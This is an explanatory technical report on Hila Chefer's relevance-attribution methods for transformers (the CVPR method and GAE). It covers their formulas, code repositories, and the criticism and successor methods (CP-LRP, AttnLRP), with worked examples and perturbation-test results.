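# Hila Chefer's transformer relevance methods: reception, criticism and successors

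## What Chefer's two methods compute, and who took up the code

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of small pieces, updating each piece with information from the others. Transformers dominate text processing and are widely used in computer vision. Their predictions are hard to trace back to the input, so researchers have built attribution methods, which score how much each word or image patch contributed to a given prediction. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University presented two such methods in 2021, at the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV, and released the code for both. In this report, the first is called the CVPR method and the second GAE, for Generic Attention Explainability. Both became common baselines and drew criticism of their theory and supporting experiments.

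### Tokens, attention and relevance

A transformer splits its input into tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. The network represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. Many classifiers add an artificial token called [CLS] and choose a class from its final vector alone, so the other tokens can affect the prediction only through their effect on that vector.

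Tokens exchange information in the attention layers. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, compares queries with keys, and mixes the values accordingly:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of a query vector. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to all the tokens. Softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrix. The skip connections and LayerNorm around the heads make attribution harder. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread.

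One of the simplest attribution methods is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. For the function $3x_1 - 2x_2$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, the scores are 3 and −4, which sum to the output, −1. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input, so the scores usually don't sum to the output.

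Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score instead and passes it backward as "relevance", splitting it layer by layer with a fixed rule for each type of layer. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron that holds relevance 8, a proportional rule gives them 6 and 2. The requirement of conservation is that total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the input scores sum to the model's output. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, treat conservation as what distinguishes a decomposition of the prediction from a mere ranking of pixels.

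Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses only the attention matrices. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results across all layers. The [CLS] row of the product is the explanation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) writes each factor as $\tfrac{1}{2}(A + I)$, which rescales the scores without changing their order. Rollout produces the same map for every class, and it counts every attention weight as support for the prediction.

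Researchers often check such a map with a perturbation test, in which they remove parts of the input in order of their scores and track the model's output. Accuracy should drop quickly when they remove the highest-scoring parts first, and slowly when they start with the lowest.

### The CVPR method

Elena Voita and colleagues had applied LRP to transformers in 2019, but only to rank attention heads and prune the weaker ones. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) introduced a method for mapping how relevant each part of the input is to a chosen class. The method makes two backward passes from that class, one for gradients and one for relevance, and combines the results at each attention layer.

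The relevance pass begins with 1 at the chosen class and 0 at all others. At a layer with inputs $X_j$ and outputs $L_i$, the general rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i X_j\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial X_j}\,\frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

The general rule is Gradient × Input within a single layer, with each product divided by the neuron's output. Transformers use activation functions that can output negative values, so for layers with learned weights Chefer and colleagues keep only the contributions $x_j w_{ji}$ that are not negative. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron, the general rule gives them shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, while the filtered rule gives them 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

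Attention breaks conservation of relevance because the product $AV$ multiplies two activations, and the rule has to assign relevance to both. For example, suppose $A$ and $V$ are the single numbers 0.5 and 4, and their product, 2, has relevance 1. The first factor receives $0.5 \times 4 / 2 = 1$ and the second also receives 1, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues derive the same factor of two for matrices of any size.

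Skip connections have a different problem. Addition preserves the total relevance, but the relevance assigned to each branch can become very large when the two branches nearly cancel. In the paper's example, the branches are $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$, which always sum to 1. With $a = 10$ and relevance 1 at the output, one branch receives about 22,026 and the other about −22,025.

A single normalisation handles both problems. Write $S_u$ and $S_v$ for the relevance totals of the two operands and $S$ for the total that arrived from above. Each score of the first operand becomes

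$$\bar R^{u}_j = R^{u}_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the second operand gets the same treatment. In the multiplication example each factor now receives half. In the skip example each branch also ends up with roughly half, including the one that had a large negative score. That is a real side effect. The formula forces both totals to lie between 0 and $S$, so a branch whose relevance was negative on balance comes out positive, with the signs of its individual scores reversed. The bound also covers totals only: large scores of opposite sign can survive inside one branch.

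From this pass the method takes the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention matrix in each block $b$. It multiplies that relevance, entry by entry, with the gradient of the class score, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^{+}\right], \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)} \bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(B)}$$

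Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\mathbb{E}_h$ means the average over heads, and $+$ means that negative values are set to zero. Block 1 is nearest the output. The last step is rollout with each layer's attention matrix replaced by a different one. The user reads the [CLS] row of $C$ and drops the entries for special tokens. For an image, the user then arranges the remaining entries as a grid and enlarges it to the original size. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid.

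The map depends on the class because the gradients do. An image with two objects gives a different map for each, and the paper's text examples show the evidence in a film review for either a positive or a negative verdict. BERT, the language model in those examples, splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two halves support opposite verdicts.

Nishankar and colleagues describe the CVPR method as conserving relevance on ordinary transformers. This is true of the relevance pass but not of the finished map. Multiplying by gradients, clipping and adding the identity each change the total, so the final patch scores need not sum to the class score.

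### GAE, and why LRP went

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the relevance of the attention matrix with the attention matrix itself:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$R$ starts as the identity because each token contains only its own information before the first attention layer. The update then runs through the layers from input to output. Adding $\bar A R$ to $R$ is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I + \bar A$, so for a model with only self-attention, the two methods' formulas differ in one symbol.

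Suppose a model classifies a short review as positive, and in one head [CLS] attends to itself, to "good" and to "not".

| Token | Attention | Gradient | Product | GAE, after clipping | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The negative gradient means that more attention to "not" would lower the positive score. Rollout doesn't use the gradient and gives "not" half the weight of "good". GAE gives "not" zero, which keeps counter-evidence out of the map but also makes a word that lowers the class score look the same as a word that has no effect on it. If the score for "negative" were the opposite of the score for "positive", every gradient would change sign in the map for "negative", and "not" would be the only token left, with a value of 0.3.

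Clipping comes before averaging, so one head's negative score doesn't cancel another's positive score. If one head gives a token +1 and another gives it −1, clipping changes the −1 to 0 and the average is 0.5. Averaging first would give 0.

The main purpose of GAE was to reach models that the CVPR method could not explain. Some vision-language models use co-attention, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. GAE then keeps four relevance matrices: text to text, image to image, and one for each direction between them. The first two start as identities and the cross-modal ones start at zero. With $q$ for the modality that asks and $k$ for the one that supplies context, a co-attention layer triggers two updates:

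$$R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + (\bar R^{qq})^{T} \bar A\, \bar R^{kk}, \qquad R^{qq} \leftarrow R^{qq} + \bar A R^{kq}$$

The first carries forward the mixing that has already happened within each modality. The second accounts for information that went from $q$ to $k$ and back. The bars on $\bar R^{qq}$ and $\bar R^{kk}$ mark another normalisation. Multiplying by gradients tends to make the accumulated values small compared with the identity matrix, so Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, scale each row to sum to 1, and add the identity back. This gives a token's own content and its context equal weight. Later self-attention layers also update the cross-modal matrices, through $R^{qk} \leftarrow R^{qk} + \bar A R^{qk}$.

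Encoder-decoder models need fewer matrices because information flows only from the encoder to the decoder. The paper's example is DETR, an object detector whose decoder holds one query for each candidate object. Row $j$ of the decoder-to-encoder matrix shows which image regions mattered for detection $j$.

Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP partly for a practical reason. It needs a custom version of every layer in the network, while GAE needs a few hooks, small functions that copy the attention matrices and their gradients as the model runs. They also had evidence from perturbation tests on VisualBERT, a vision-language model with only self-attention. The two methods mostly scored about the same, but GAE did clearly better when the tests removed words in ascending order of score. Chefer and colleagues conclude from this that LRP is "unnecessary", and they count the very small differences on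 ViT as a further indication. These results support the narrower claim that the relevance pass added little that those tests could detect. Because GAE omits that pass, objections to the relevance rule or its normalisation apply only to the CVPR method, while objections to the clipping or the rollout-style product apply to both.

### The repositories and their users

The first repository holds the CVPR method, with notebooks for ViT, DeiT (a ViT trained on less data) and BERT, and scripts that reproduce the paper's segmentation, perturbation and text experiments. Ecosyste.ms' *hila-chefer/Transformer-Explainability*, an index entry for the project, lists 1,854 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 247 forks (copies) in March 2025. The second repository holds GAE, with notebooks for DETR, ViT, the question-answering model LXMERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions, and scripts for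 VisualBERT. Ecosyste.ms' *hila-chefer/transformer-mm-explainability* lists 847 stars and 110 forks in April 2025, and SrcLog's *Transformer-MM-Explainability* lists 906 and 116 a year later. The 2025 entry dates the last change to the code to August 2023, so people were still finding the project long after that change. Stars show interest but are weak evidence of how many people ran the code.

The third-party Python package *Explanation techniques for Transformer-based architectures*, available on PyPI, builds on the first repository. It provides the CVPR method for BERT and the related language models RoBERTa and XLNet, and for vision transformers.

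Several advantages help explain why the code became a default comparison. GAE needs one forward and one backward pass per explanation, the usual requirement for gradient methods according to Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. Methods that mask the input repeatedly need far more computation. The maps are class-specific, unlike rollout's, and a newcomer can get a result for a standard model from a notebook without writing the hooks. There was also little competition in the early years. In the 57 papers that Eshghi and colleagues review, Chefer's two are the only ones in the category of transformer-based explanations, although other transformer methods appear under different headings.

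Most of the 2026 comparisons are in vision. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares its method only with GAE, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each stitched to a picture of a zebra so that a second class is present. The comparison is limited to GAE because perturbation experiments take a lot of computation and GAE is the closest relative of the paper's own method. The two methods performed similarly when the highest-scored regions were removed first, and GAE did worse when the lowest-scored regions were removed first. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) compare several methods on vision transformers, including one labelled Chefer-LRP. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) cite the CVPR paper for its evaluation too, as one of several works that score maps with the deletion and insertion metrics. Petsiuk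 and colleagues introduced those metrics, which track the class probability as the highest-scored pixels are removed from an image or added to a blank one.

There is little recent evidence of Chefer's methods being used on language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) is mainly about language models, but it runs Chefer's gradient-weighted rollout in a ViT example. Its comparisons on subject-verb agreement and arithmetic use other baselines, including Gradient × Input and AttnLRP, a 2024 method that extends LRP into the attention layer. Vision studies don't always use Chefer's code either. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers 13 attribution methods, including rollout and AttnLRP, but neither of Chefer's.

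This use doesn't show that the maps are correct. A new method that beats GAE on a perturbation test is better only by that test, and both methods' maps may still misrepresent what the model relied on. Papers also name the methods differently, so readers have to check which one a paper ran. The ICCV paper calls its predecessor "Transformer attribution", the AttnLRP paper lists GAE as Grad×AttnRoll, and Wróbel and colleagues describe "CheferCAM" as attention maps weighted by their gradients, which is the GAE formula.

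Multiplying one matrix per layer also depends on every layer holding the same tokens and each token being able to attend to all the others. Newer vision models such as Swin restrict attention to local windows and merge patches between stages, so their matrices can't simply be multiplied together. Nishankar and colleagues point out that the CVPR method defines no rule for windowed attention or patch merging.

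Some researchers have changed Chefer's formula. In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) suspected that many attention heads add only noise to the relevance pass, so they keep only two kinds. Syntactic heads usually give their largest weight to a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as subject or direct object. Positional heads give it to the same relative position, such as the next word, more than 80 per cent of the time. A mask removes relevance from all other heads, and a normalisation modelled on Chefer's restores the total. The remaining steps are those of the CVPR formula: multiply the gradient by relevance, clip, average, add the identity and take the product. On five classification and two question-answering datasets, the paper reports gains of 3 to 33 per cent over eight baselines. Those gains concern the choice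 of heads, and the paper did not test the clipping or the product it kept from Chefer's formula.

Other work has extended the formula to Mamba models, which process sequences without explicit attention matrices. Chefer later used relevance maps to train more robust image classifiers and to steer image generators as they produce images.

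## Ali et al. (2022): attribution scores that do not add up to the output

The final scores of the CVPR method and of GAE need not sum to the model's output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) argue in *XAI for Transformers* that attribution scores should sum to the output. They prove that Gradient × Input fails this requirement in two kinds of transformer layer and propose a fix that later papers call CP-LRP. Lior Wolf co-wrote both this paper and the two Chefer papers.

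### Checking the total one layer at a time

Gradient × Input gives each value $x_i$, whether in the input or in a hidden layer, the score $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, where $f$ is the model's output. Ali and colleagues combine this with the chain rule, which links the gradients of successive layers, and arrive at the same general relevance rule as the CVPR paper. Gradient × Input is therefore a form of LRP, and they can check conservation separately for each component. For a component with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, conservation requires the scores $R(x_i)$ to have the same total as the scores $R(y_j)$.

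Many older networks pass this check. Doubling the input doubles the output of a linear layer without biases and of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. For functions with this property, Gradient × Input scores sum exactly to the output. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove a similar result for standard convolutional networks with biases, as long as the biases receive scores too. Attention heads and LayerNorm don't have this doubling property.

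An attention head outputs a weighted average of tokens, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$. A token affects this average through its content and also through its influence on the weights $p_{ij}$, and the gradient counts both effects. Proposition 3.1 gives the result:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $x'_j$ are the tokens that supply the queries, $q_{ij}$ are the match scores before the softmax, and the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. Match scores depend on the content of the tokens, so the covariance is rarely zero. The proposition assumes that the tokens and match scores average to zero, but it doesn't need to, because the longer formula in the paper's appendix reduces to the same covariance term.

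For example, take a query with value 1 and two tokens with values 1 and −1, and let each match score be the query times the token. The softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.76.

| Input | Gradient × Input | Gradient × Input with fixed attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| First token (1) | 1.09 | 0.88 |
| Second token (−1) | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Query (1) | 0.42 | 0 |
| Total | 1.60 | 0.76 |

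The ordinary scores add up to more than twice the output. They also give the second token a small positive score, even though that token lowers the average. In other cases the extra term is negative, so an explanation can overstate one head's contribution and understate another's.

The effect of LayerNorm is more drastic. Proposition 3.2 states that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

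where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Take a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the example in Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), *AttnLRP*. About one millionth of the total relevance survives. This happens because doubling every input to LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged, and the sum of the Gradient × Input scores measures the effect of exactly that kind of scaling. The proposition limits only the total. Individual scores can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel.

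How much this loss affects the whole network depends on where LayerNorm sits relative to the skip connections. In a pre-norm transformer, the skip connection bypasses LayerNorm and carries its share of the relevance around the layer intact. In a post-norm transformer such as BERT, LayerNorm comes after the two branches have joined, so the relevance of both must pass through it. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes the same difference for gradients and RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm. Pre-norm models such as GPT-2 and ViT also apply a final LayerNorm before the output, with no skip connection around it, so all their relevance still passes through LayerNorm once.

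### The repair and its cost

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants while they compute the explanation. The prediction itself stays the same. Each attention head then acts as a linear layer with weights $p_{ij}$, so the usual proportional rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

LayerNorm also becomes linear, because it now subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. In code, the method consists of a few calls to `detach()`, which stops gradients from flowing through a value, followed by ordinary Gradient × Input. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the method took 0.012 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 0.017 for Gradient × Input and 0.016 for GAE.

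In the example above, fixing the weights brings the total back to 0.76. In a full model, the total only approximately matches the output, because the biases in linear layers absorb some relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri et al., 2025) reports that early implementations also lacked a rule for the activation functions in the MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately. Ali and colleagues sum the scores of embeddings that already include each token's position, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that leaving out the positional part breaks conservation.

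The drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance. In the example, the query's relevance drops from 0.42 to 0, although changing the query would change the output. In self-attention, every token also supplies a value, so it can still receive relevance for its content, but not for directing attention. If the word "when" in a question makes a model attend to a date, that attention step assigns relevance to the date and not to "when". Achtibat and colleagues object that this makes explanations less faithful and prevents analysis of the query and key layers.

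Researchers still use the attention rule. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) includes it in a comparison of explanation methods on models that identify cell types. LRP was the most faithful kind of explanation on every architecture.

### How much of this applies to Chefer's methods

Both proofs concern Gradient × Input. The evidence that GAE breaks conservation is a plot in the appendix, which shows that the sum of GAE's scores doesn't track the model's output on SST-2. This result was almost inevitable, because GAE starts from the identity matrix and adds only non-negative values, so its scores can never sum to a negative output.

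The propositions could also matter indirectly, because GAE weights attention by gradients that pass back through the same LayerNorm and attention layers, which could distort the ranking of tokens. Mehri and colleagues tested this with a correction that treats attention weights and LayerNorm denominators as constants, as CP-LRP does, and makes a similar change to the activation functions. They applied it to several attribution methods on a ViT and removed the highest-scoring parts of each image first. GAE's average over four image datasets rose from 53.4 to 55.2, where higher is better. FullGrad+, which adds up Gradient × Input scores from all layers and includes the biases, rose from 48.1 to 62.8. The distortion is therefore real for GAE but small, at least on this test.

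Ali and colleagues did not test the CVPR method. Its relevance pass normalises the total relevance to 1 at every layer, and Achtibat and colleagues list it among the methods that pass relevance through LayerNorm unchanged, so the collapse in Proposition 3.2 does not occur in this method. The method loses the total only when it clips, averages and multiplies to produce the final map. Arras and colleagues, however, exclude the CVPR method from their comparison partly because, in their view, it fails to conserve relevance inside attention layers. This is true of the rule before normalisation, but Chefer and colleagues prove that normalisation restores the total.

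### The perturbation tests

Ali and colleagues ran two tests on nine datasets, seven of text and two of graphs. The graph datasets were BACE, which consists of molecules, and MNIST superpixels, which turns handwritten digits into graphs of small image regions. For these two, they used Graphormer, a transformer for graph data. They did not test ViTs or vision-language models, the kinds of model for which Chefer and colleagues designed GAE.

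The activation test starts from an empty input and adds parts in order of score, highest first. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The pruning test removes parts in order of absolute score, lowest first. It measures the squared change in the model's output before it becomes a probability, so lower is better. For text, a placeholder token replaces each missing word.

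| Method | SST-2 activation | SST-2 pruning | MNIST activation | MNIST pruning | BACE activation | BACE pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | 3.97 | .324 | 69.82 | .624 | 1.95 |
| GAE | .821 | 2.26 | .426 | 59.81 | .675 | 1.66 |
| Gradient × Input | .847 | 2.10 | .942 | 18.06 | .646 | 2.06 |
| Attention rule only | .855 | 2.02 | .942 | 18.03 | .645 | 2.08 |
| LayerNorm rule only | .907 | 1.78 | .947 | 17.55 | .702 | 1.65 |
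| Both rules (CP-LRP) | .908 | 1.56 | .948 | 17.49 | .707 | 1.61 |

CP-LRP did best on all nine datasets in both tests. GAE did especially badly on MNIST, where its activation score was not far above random. Ali and colleagues say this is because attention-based methods give too much relevance to the background. But the plain attention weights of the last layer scored .862 on the same test, and they don't conserve relevance either. Rollout, which multiplies matrices across layers as GAE does, scored only .358. These scores suggest that the multiplication is the problem on this model, although the paper has no experiment that isolates it.

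The pruning test also puts GAE at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to conservation. GAE sets counter-evidence to zero, so the test removes a word like "not" among the first, as if it were irrelevant, and the output can change a lot. Methods with signed scores give such a word a large negative value, so the test removes it late.

### Whether the total matters

Gradient × Input can produce good rankings even when it breaks conservation, meaning that its scores do not sum to the output. Ali et al. report that on MNIST the sums are almost anticorrelated with the output, yet Gradient × Input scores .942, only .006 below CP-LRP. GAE also breaks conservation, and which of the two methods does better varies by dataset. GAE has the better activation score on BACE, on a set of tweets labelled by emotion (.675 against .652) and, narrowly, on the dialogue dataset Semaine.

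On SST-2, nearly all of the gain comes from the LayerNorm rule, which alone reaches .907 in the activation test, compared with .855 for the attention rule alone. The attention rule helps in pruning once the LayerNorm rule is in place, but on its own it lowers the activation score on the film-review dataset IMDB from .920 to .911. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of conservation, because a model with only one of the rules still breaks conservation in the other kind of layer. Mehri and colleagues suggest that the LayerNorm rule might work for another reason, by blocking unhelpful negative signals that ordinary gradients send through the denominator.

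CP-LRP's lead did not carry over to images. In the ViT deletion test by Mehri and colleagues, it averaged 33.9, above random scores (26.9) but behind Gradient × Input (37.0) and far behind GAE (53.4). Achtibat and colleagues blame noisy gradients in vision transformers, which conservation does not remove. They raised CP-LRP's faithfulness score on a ViT from 2.53 to 6.06 by changing the rule for linear layers. Both the old and new rules conserve relevance, apart from what the biases absorb.

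Attribution scores can break conservation without changing how they rank the tokens. Doubling every score, for example, changes the total but keeps the order. Scores can also satisfy conservation without explaining the output, as when one randomly chosen token receives all of it. A break in conservation affects the ranking only if it changes some scores relative to others. The covariance term can do this because it differs from head to head, and this is the most plausible link between the proofs and the test results.

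Conservation matters more when people read the scores as amounts. Achtibat and colleagues value it because it relates the size of each score to the size of the output. Ali and colleagues used their scores this way to look for bias in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews. They ranked names by relevance across many sentences and found that "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the classification most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards negative. This comparison requires a score of 0.3 to mean the same in every sentence. GAE's scores have no such common scale, and a perturbation test that only ranks the parts of a single input can't detect this problem. Conservation also helps find bugs. Arras and colleagues suggest setting a model's biases to zero and checking that the scores sum exactly to the output.

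Even when attribution scores are meant as amounts, a correct total does not guarantee that each score is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all preserve a total but divide it differently. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that a conserving rule can assign different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

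Some researchers also doubt that attribution scores should always add up to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects the requirement as too restrictive, and includes a proof that it leads to a contradiction unless the method specifies a baseline, a reference input against which to measure contributions. Achtibat and colleagues make a narrower objection about the softmax. When all $N$ of its inputs are zero, it still outputs $1/N$ for each of them. Requiring the scores to add up exactly would credit the inputs with that output, so Achtibat and colleagues let a bias term absorb part of the relevance.

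## AttnLRP (2024) and the corrections that followed it

CP-LRP passes no relevance to queries and keys. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues presented AttnLRP, which does pass relevance to them, using new rules for the softmax and for products of two activations. Their paper also criticises both of Chefer's methods, the CVPR method mostly for its relevance pass and GAE for what its finished map leaves out.

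### Passing relevance through the softmax

The CVPR method passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, so each match score receives the same relevance as its attention weight. This conserves total relevance, but Achtibat and colleagues show that it can make individual relevance values become extremely large, because the softmax turns even a match score of zero into a positive weight, and the next step backward divides by the match score.

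Suppose a match score of 0.001 is the sum of two query-key products, 1 and −0.999, and its attention weight has a relevance of 0.1. The match score receives that 0.1, and splitting it in proportion to the two products gives them relevances of 100 and −99.9. These still sum to 0.1, but each is about a thousand times larger in magnitude, and this can happen again in every layer.

AttnLRP uses a different rule:

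$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a match score and $s_i$ is its attention weight. The factor $x_i$ cancels the later division. If the weights in the row have a total relevance of 0.3, the match score above receives 0.001 × (0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.00004, and its two products receive about 0.04 and −0.04. A bias term absorbs the rest. Arras and colleagues point out that this rule is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax alone, so by design AttnLRP does not conserve relevance exactly at this step.

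Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the instability with the language model LLaMA 2-7b answering a question about a 1922 Everest expedition. With the unchanged-relevance rule, scores ranged between about −10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵, and the map looked like random noise. AttnLRP's and CP-LRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4. The failing run used AttnLRP's rules everywhere except in the softmax, so it shows the effect this one rule can have in a large language model. The run did not test the complete CVPR method, which also normalises relevance, although that step bounds only the totals. GAE avoids the problem because it has no relevance pass.

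### Products, normalisation and noisy images

An attention head's output is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP divides the output's relevance among these products in proportion to their size, then gives half of each share to the weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The equal split matches the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be added. The product is zero until all the factors are present, so each receives equal credit.

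Achtibat and colleagues object that the CVPR method's normalisation conserves relevance but does not follow from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each layer by a linear function to calculate contributions. For attention products, the two methods' rules still agree apart from $\varepsilon$, because both factors start with the same total relevance and Chefer's normalisation therefore halves every score, as AttnLRP does. The methods differ at skip connections, where the CVPR method adjusts the totals of the two branches and AttnLRP splits relevance in proportion to the branches' values.

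AttnLRP, CP-LRP and the CVPR method all pass relevance through LayerNorm's normalisation step unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero.

The earlier example of a single head, with a query of 1 and two tokens of 1 and −1, shows the combined effect of the attention rules:

| Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First token (1) | 0.881 | 0.493 |
| Second token (−1) | −0.119 | −0.007 |
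| Query (1) | 0 | 0.105 |
| Total | 0.762 | 0.591 |

The query now receives credit for directing attention. The softmax's bias term absorbs the missing 0.171. The second token's score falls close to zero because its negative contribution as a value nearly cancels its positive contribution as a key.

To reduce the gradient noise in vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule, an older LRP rule that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. If the output is positive, the rule multiplies each positive contribution by 1 + γ and then splits the neuron's relevance $R$ in proportion to the results. Leaving biases aside, an input with contribution $z_i$ receives

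$$R_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}\,R, \qquad c_i = \begin{cases}(1+\gamma)\,z_i & \text{if } z_i > 0\\ z_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Contributions of 3, 1 and −2 receive shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 when γ is 0, and 1, 0.33 and −0.33 when γ is 1. As γ grows without limit, the shares approach 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Chefer's first method, the CVPR method, already applied this extreme version of the remedy to layers with learned weights. AttnLRP uses much smaller values of γ, 0.25 for the convolution applied to the image and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention. Achtibat and colleagues found these settings by a search and warn that other models may need different ones.

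### Objections to the finished maps

The final map of the CVPR method multiplies relevance by the gradient. Relevance is roughly an activation times a gradient, so the gradient enters twice, and Achtibat and colleagues describe the result as approximating a mean squared relevance. Squaring exaggerates large scores, and a score no longer corresponds to a share of the output. The description is loose because the relevance pass includes a filter, so relevance is not exactly attention times gradient. The criticism matters to anyone who reads the scores as amounts, but it does not show that the method ranks tokens wrongly.

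Achtibat and colleagues object that GAE scores can only be positive and therefore cannot show evidence against a prediction. The CVPR method also clips negative values, so the objection applies to both methods' final maps. They also note that GAE cannot score neurons outside the attention weights, although much of a language model's factual knowledge appears to be stored in the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

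AttnLRP does assign relevance to those neurons. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that also responds to other sentences about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and amplified another, associated with sweets. The model then placed ice bears among the "sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that relevance scores can help find neurons worth altering, but one example is little evidence of how often they do.

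The paper's remaining criticism is that maps based on rollout show checkerboard patterns, because they have only one score per image patch and are then enlarged. In the paper's examples, almost every method has some checkerboard effect, and rollout, GAE and AtMan (which suppresses attention to one token at a time) are among the worst. A blocky map is harder to read, but it can still rank the patches correctly.

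### The main comparison

Achtibat and colleagues ran perturbation tests that set image pixels or word embeddings to zero in two orders, highest relevance first and lowest first. The score is the area between the two output curves, and higher is better. They tested ViT-B-16 on 3,200 ImageNet pictures. They tested LLaMA 2-7b on 4,000 samples each from IMDB, where the task was to classify film reviews, and Wikipedia, where it was to predict the next word.

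| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| GAE | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every column, but GAE beats CP-LRP on two of the three tasks, narrowly on ImageNet and clearly on Wikipedia. This conflicts with the ranking in Ali et al., where CP-LRP scored best on every test, and shows that better conservation did not reliably produce a better order of tokens. GAE's Wikipedia score excludes samples on which its calculation returned invalid numbers.

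On ImageNet, the new attention rules add very little. Adding the γ-rule alone to CP-LRP closes about 96 per cent of the gap to AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision models when speed matters. KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions from 2,000 altered copies of each image, also did much better than GAE, scoring 4.71.

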